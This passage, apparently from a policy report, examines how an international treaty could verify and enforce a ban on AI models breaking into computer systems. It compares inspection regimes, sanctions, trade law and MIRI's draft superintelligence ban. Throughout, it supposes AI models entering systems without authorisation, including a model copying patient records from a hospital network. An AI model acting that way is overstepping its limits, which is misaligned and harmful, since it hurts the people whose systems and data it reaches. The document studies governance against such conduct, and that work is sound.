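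Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners act under the law and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's consent. The arrangements cover only two companies, and METR works in both, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both sets of findings. None of the evaluators can determine whether a government is running its own AI programme.

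#### A new body on the nuclear model

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. States declare their material and facilities, and inspectors verify the declarations with visits, seals, cameras and measurements. They also compare buildings with their plans to check for hidden rooms. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through such tools one by one as a guide to options for AI.

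The nuclear model suits chips fairly well, since inspectors can count chips and track them from the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a similar international body that would keep a register of chips, oversee the production of monitoring devices and test a random sample of those devices. If an attacker tampered with 1,000 devices and the body tested one device in every thousand, it would have about a 63% chance of testing at least one tampered device. National intelligence agencies would support the body's work.

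The IAEA model suits break-ins less well because a break-in leaves no material to weigh or measure. IAEA inspectors also depend heavily on access. Iraq concealed a weapons programme from them until 1991, and North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. States responded to the Iraqi case by drafting an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but joining is optional.

#### A new body on the chemical model

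The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is closer to what a red lines treaty would need, because it routinely inspects private companies that make products with both peaceful and harmful uses. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can also request a challenge inspection of another party at short notice. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

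No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Governments may fear a diplomatic row, or embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty should therefore rely on routine inspections, which don't imply an accusation, and keep challenge inspections in reserve.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. An AI agreement could not copy that provision, because the computers would hold most of the evidence. It would instead need rules on which records inspectors may read.

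#### Access, publication and vetoes compared

| Body | Access | Publication | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models | Must protect trade secrets | Nobody directly, though a provider can go to court |
| AI institutes | Mainly by agreement with developers | Depends on each agreement | The developer or the institute's government |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Independent, with narrow redactions | Anthropic cannot veto reports |
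| Evaluators at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Independent, with redactions and possible delays | OpenAI can limit the scope |
| IAEA | Declared sites, and others if the state has accepted the additional protocol | Detailed findings normally go to governments only | A state can reject individual inspectors |
| OPCW | Declared sites, and others through challenge inspections | Detailed findings normally go to governments only | Three-quarters of the Executive Council, for a challenge inspection |

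No existing body combines a right of access, freedom to publish and authority over governments, so the best arrangement would divide the work. National regulators would check companies, and national law would give embedded evaluators the right to stay and to publish their findings. A small treaty inspectorate would check the regulators by examining their files and a random sample of the original logs. It could begin with a few dozen specialists, because enforcing the ban on unauthorised entry would not require monitoring every chip.

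### Sample duties for unauthorised entry

The following text would give such an inspectorate the evidence it needs:

The agreement would require each party to make developers and operators search their records for unauthorised entry at least every three months, report any entry within 72 hours of discovering it, and keep the records for two years. Each party would have to send these reports to the inspectorate and state what its regulator did about them. Inspectors could examine original records on a developer's premises and question its staff in private. The developer could redact trade secrets from a published report, but not the finding on whether an entry took place. An inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the other parties voted against it within 24 hours. The party under inspection would have no vote.

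The figures are only examples. If the agreement had ten parties, seven of the other nine would have to oppose an inspection to stop it, so a government could not protect its own developers from inspection with the help of only one or two allies.

Paragraph 3 would probably cause the most difficulty because, once a model is on sale, its logs contain customers' private conversations and business documents. Data protection law may prevent a foreign inspector from reading these. Drafters could limit inspectors to records of tests and of connections to outside systems, and let them open a customer's conversation only when those records point to a particular break-in.

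## Responding to breaches and to states outside the treaty

Inspectors may find that a government has ignored a break-in by a domestic developer's AI model. The other parties then need a response strong enough to make the government act, but not so damaging to themselves that they never use it. They also need a policy on states that never joined the treaty, because those states have broken no promise.

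### A ladder of responses

The table lists six responses, from mildest to most severe. Drafters would have to create the decision rules for the first three. The other three rely mainly on powers that states or the UN already have.

| Response | Who decides | Who bears the cost | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical help | The parties, through a common fund | The parties that pay into the fund | The donors, or a state that refuses help |
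| Public finding | The treaty's inspectorate | The state it names, and that state's developers | Nobody, if the inspectorate can publish without a vote |
| Suspension of treaty benefits | The other parties, by a two-thirds vote | The suspended state and its developers | More than a third of the other parties |
| Market exclusion | Each party's own regulator | The developer and its customers | A court, or a government that fears retaliation |
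| Limits on chips and cloud computing | The states that supply them | The target, and suppliers that lose sales | Any major supplier state that refuses to take part |
| Referral to the Security Council | Nine of the Council's 15 members | Every state that must apply the sanctions | Any of the five permanent members |

Technical help suits a government that wants to comply but can't. For example, a small country's regulator may have nobody who can interpret a model's logs. Help is useless if the government is protecting a favoured company, so the inspectorate has to work out early which problem it faces.

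A public finding takes few resources and can still matter to a powerful state. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that if members of an agreement cannot physically halt one another's AI development, their main reason to comply is the damage a breach would do to their reputations. The inspectorate should publish its evidence with the finding, because an accusation does little damage if nobody believes it.

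Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the other parties can suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but a joint decision to do so must be unanimous. Drafters can choose an easier rule. In 2021, for example, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

Losing a vote is a mild penalty, so a red lines treaty should offer a more valuable benefit that the parties can withdraw after a breach. They could agree to recognise one another's approvals, so that a developer whose safety case satisfied one regulator could release its model in every member state. Suspending recognition of a state's approvals would penalise it more heavily than taking away its vote. The parties should never suspend the prohibition or the inspections, because that would release the offending state from the duties it had broken.

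Market exclusion also harms customers. A hospital that had built its booking system on an excluded model would have to replace it.

Limits on chips depend on a few countries, since Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines TSMC needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests stronger limits, such as revoking licences to use computing power or making chips deactivate themselves. Either measure would slow the training of new models but wouldn't reliably stop a state from running an existing one, so chip limits are a poor response to a single break-in.

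The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's first nuclear test in 2006. North Korea kept its weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The United States and China could each veto any Council measure against their own AI developers.

### How the Montreal Protocol combined help and trade limits

The Montreal Protocol covers chemicals such as CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty. Members therefore had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exporting them to non-members in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals. A non-member could avoid these trade restrictions by showing that it met the same standards as members.

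Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also agreed to set up a fund to cover the cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer members have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

The parties responded similarly when Russia, a member, announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline. They supported international funding to help it switch away from the chemicals, but restricted its exports of them. Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000.

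Every UN member state now belongs to the Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally targeted. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040. The trade limits' contribution to this success is hard to isolate because the fund and affordable substitutes also helped.

Several of the conditions behind this success are missing for AI:

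- The Protocol could enter into force only when its members accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, so non-members lost access to most of the market. A coalition without the United States and China would mainly cut itself off from the leading models.
- Customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs. A model can cross a border over the internet, and anyone can copy an open-weight model.
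- Scientists can measure CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. No instrument can measure the world's total of AI break-ins.

The lack of substitutes is a serious problem for a treaty that limits how capable models can be, since developers have nothing equally valuable to sell instead. It matters much less for the rule on computer systems, because customers still want a model that respects other people's access controls.

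### How the Financial Action Task Force enforces non-binding standards

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The standards are not legally binding, but FATF (2026) reports that more than 200 jurisdictions work with it.

Experts from other countries first evaluate how well a country applies FATF's standards. If they find serious weaknesses, the country normally has about a year to make progress. FATF may then put it on the "grey list". FATF explains that a country on this list has committed to an action plan with deadlines and will face closer monitoring. The "black list" is for countries with the most serious weaknesses, and FATF asks other countries to apply stricter checks to those listed or take countermeasures against them.

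Countries do leave the FATF grey list. South Africa and Nigeria, added in February 2023, came off in October 2025 after completing the required measures, as did Burkina Faso and Mozambique, according to Digital Policy Alert's *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025). In February 2026 FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, and in June it removed Algeria and Namibia after visiting them.

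Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that listing reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Some of this effect may reflect other problems in the listed countries. Completing an action plan also does not prove that money laundering has fallen.

Banks impose these costs, not FATF itself. They can face heavy penalties at home if they handle criminal money, so they check customers from listed countries more carefully or refuse to serve them. This pressure works because most countries need access to banks in a few financial centres.

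AI has no equivalent of the banks. Cloud companies, insurers and large customers could play a similar role, but only if their own governments required them to check which models they supplied, insured or used. FATF also has detailed standards and decades of experience in judging whether countries meet them.

Listing is less useful against powerful states. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not put it on either list, despite Ukraine's requests. A list for AI would therefore work better against smaller countries that use weak enforcement to attract developers than against the countries where most leading developers are now.

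### What a member may lawfully do against a non-member

A non-member has not breached the treaty, so members cannot punish it for failing to enforce the treaty's rules. They can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing visas or ending voluntary research cooperation. They may suspend a duty they owe the non-member only if it has broken some other obligation to them, for instance by knowingly letting attacks be launched from its territory.

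#### The same rules for every seller

The legally safest measure is a market rule that applies to all sellers, like the EU's rules for general-purpose models. WTO rules generally forbid a member to treat one member's goods worse than another's, or imported goods worse than its own. Similar rules cover services, which probably include most online access to AI models, but the duty to treat foreign services no worse than domestic ones applies only in sectors where a country has accepted it. A requirement that every model pass the same break-in test is therefore much easier to defend than a ban on all models from countries outside the treaty.

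A dispute about shrimp shows how a government can qualify for an exception to WTO trade rules. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the ban, partly because the United States insisted on essentially its own method and had negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries. The United States then agreed to accept other equally effective methods and made a genuine effort to negotiate. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised rules.

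A red lines treaty should follow the revised version. If a developer in a non-member state can show that its safeguards are as effective as the treaty requires, members should let it sell its model.

#### Export controls and the security exceptions

WTO rules also limit export restrictions, so governments usually defend controls on chips on national security grounds. The WTO agreements let a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as "war or other emergency in international relations". Another exception covers supplies for armed forces.

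In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. It found that one existed between Russia and Ukraine, and accepted Russia's restrictions on goods in transit. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' argument that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, but the Appellate Body had been unable to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling never took effect.

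A series of attacks on hospitals by a company's model might count as an emergency in international relations if the company's government refused to stop them, but a single break-in probably would not.

Trade law limits a government that respects its rulings far more than one that can ignore them without serious consequences. Members of a red lines treaty should still avoid using the security exception to justify ordinary safety rules, because that would make it easier for other governments to use it to justify protectionism.

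### What it costs to enforce rules against a powerful state

Applying the same law to everyone does not prevent retaliation. The EU's digital laws cover companies from any country, but many of the largest companies they affect are American, and the US government calls the laws discriminatory.

On 16 December 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened to use "every tool at its disposal", including fees or restrictions on foreign services, if the EU did not change course in a dispute over digital tax, Transport Topics reported. The office named European companies that had benefited from access to the American market, including DHL, SAP and the AI developer Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. A company can therefore be targeted over a dispute even if it did nothing wrong.

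In early 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, which he had imposed under an emergency powers law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires it to investigate a foreign practice before imposing tariffs.

The dispute escalated in July, when the EU fined Google €890 million for breaking its digital competition rules. The US trade representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). The next day, Trump announced a formal investigation into the EU's trade practices, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He also promised new tariffs, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026), and warned that the EU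 would pay "a very big price", as quoted by Soares.

The investigation appears not to have begun by late November. An opinion article, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging Trump to open it. But even a threat has a price. The EU exported roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. At that volume, an extra tariff of one percentage point would come to:

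0.01 × €530 billion = €5.3 billion a year

This is about six times the Google fine. American importers would pay the duty, but European exporters would lose sales or have to cut their prices. Carmakers and wine producers would then have good reason to lobby against fining a technology company.

On the American side, Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* that the EU's competition rules target the largest American technology companies. They prefer negotiation and regard retaliation as a last resort. Townhall also quotes France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, as calling the money from another Google fine "a new revenue stream". Remarks like that make it easier to present enforcement as a way of raising money. Fines under a red lines treaty should therefore go to victims and the technical help fund,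 not to government budgets.

European governments may be growing less cautious. Chapman's *'Tide is turning'* summarises a Politico report in which diplomats and others said many countries were less wary of a clash after Trump's party lost the midterm elections. But some of these comments were anonymous, and they came before any new tariffs over digital rules.

Treaty members could share the burden by agreeing to respond jointly if another country punished one of them for enforcing a red line. A 2023 EU law already allows the EU to retaliate against economic coercion. The rule on computer systems would also be harder to oppose than competition law, because the leading American developers have already promised at the White House that their models will not hack systems in unintended ways.

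### The strictest published design

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, published a full draft agreement to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement.

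#### Limits on training and research

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model from before the agreement | Prohibited |

These limits are very low. The EU presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. The agreement would allow some exceptions, such as those for medical systems and self-driving vehicles.

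It would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a developer could match a model that had taken 10^24 operations with:

10^24 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^21 operations

That is below the level at which inspectors would even have to approve the training. Compute limits alone would therefore soon stop working.

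#### Measures against violators and non-members

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members. They could also stop non-members from renting chips in members' data centres.

A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council confirmed the violation, it could order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These actions include sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force.

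States could take such actions against both members and non-members. The draft requires credible evidence and proportionate measures, and states must try other methods first except in emergencies. The attacking state must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not permanently occupy or annex territory. The council reviews the action.

A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

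#### Staged adoption

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe a possible path in six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs.
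3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. They and other countries put the full agreement into effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on society.
6. The world builds it safely.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but the two governments have not announced the promise on cyberattacks from the first stage.

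#### The case for the draft

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to be global. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and think world leaders would too if they believed the risk was real.

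They give two reasons for including military force in the text: a clear threat deters states better than a vague one, and written conditions make force harder to abuse. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that states acted against threats to their security long before modern treaties existed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that, even without a treaty, great powers will attack rivals' data centres rather than let them build superintelligence first. Delaney examines this forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

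#### Escalation

An attack on a data centre could start a war, possibly with a nuclear-armed state. It could also harm civilians who have nothing to do with AI development. After attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in 2026, some banking companies reported outages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

Under the draft, members promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation. That promise has little effect if the target is a non-member, because non-members have not made it. The council may also review an attack only after it has happened, when a mistake can no longer be undone.

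#### Legitimacy

The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and a treaty among some states cannot override this rule. The draft relies on self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) discusses a controversial doctrine under which a state may use force in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop a private group, but even that doctrine applies only after the group has carried out an armed attack.

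The draft also gives the United States and China control over everyone else. Council decisions require consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself or a finding against it. Together, they could also amend the agreement for all members without the others' consent. Scher and colleagues reply that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies and allows quick decisions. Their argument might persuade the two governments, but it gives India or Brazil little reason to join.

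#### States that refuse

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. The treaty may well have slowed the spread of these weapons, but Scher and colleagues want a stronger agreement for AI because they think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

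Proponents of a treaty hope most states will join to gain security and access to chips. A government that believes it could win the AI race might still refuse, and neither chip limits nor sanctions would be certain to stop it.

The strict exit rules could make the problem worse. A government that had decided to race would probably break the agreement rather than wait 12 months and surrender its chips. Finke argues that members are more likely to cheat if an agreement leaves them too little freedom. He recommends four months' notice, about the fastest time in which a leading data centre has been built, so that members could respond if a non-member began to catch up.

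Most of these measures would be disproportionate for a ban on unauthorised entry. A break-in can do serious harm, but other countries can usually survive it and respond afterwards. A red lines treaty can therefore tolerate some failures and does not need to authorise force.

### Responses to unauthorised entry

The following text would apply the lower steps of the ladder to the rule on computer systems:

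> 1. If a party does not investigate a reported entry within 60 days, the inspectorate shall offer technical help. If the party still does not act within a further 30 days, the inspectorate shall publish its findings.
> 2. If the party has still not acted 90 days after publication, the other parties may, by a two-thirds majority, stop recognising safety cases that the party's regulator has approved.
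> 3. Each party shall apply the same safeguards to every model offered in its market, wherever the developer is based, and shall accept equally effective safeguards from developers in non-member states.

The time limits are only examples.

#### The developer is in a member state that does not act

Suppose the treaty has ten parties, and a model from a developer in one of them breaks into a hospital's network in another and copies patient records. The hospital reports the break-in, but the developer's national regulator does nothing.

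After 60 days, the inspectorate offers to send specialists, which may be enough if the regulator lacked expertise. If the government refuses to investigate, the inspectorate publishes its findings a month later. It can find the government itself in breach of its duty to investigate.

The other nine parties can vote 90 days after that, about six months after the hospital's report. Six votes would be enough, so the government would need at least four allies to block the decision. If the decision passes, the developer would have to satisfy each of the nine regulators separately, and any of them could keep the developer's models off its market. That gives the developer a strong reason to ask its own government to investigate.

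Six months is too long to wait if the model is still breaking into systems. Regulators should therefore be able to use national law to suspend a dangerous model in their own markets immediately, before the vote.

#### The developer is in a non-member state

The parties cannot suspend any benefits or find the non-member in breach. The inspectorate can still publish what happened and offer help. The hospital's country can prosecute under its hacking laws, although it may need the other government's cooperation to obtain evidence or arrest anyone.

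If the developer sells a model in member states, regulators there can demand proof of adequate safeguards, fine the developer under their own laws or exclude the model. They would have to treat a domestic model with the same faults the same way. If the developer is American, members should prepare for tariff threats. A joint decision would make it harder for Washington to single out one member.

If the developer sells nothing in member states, those states have much less influence over it. They could refuse to export chips to its country, if they make any and can justify the restriction under trade law, but the developer could keep running the model on the chips it already has. The hospital's best protection would then be its own security.
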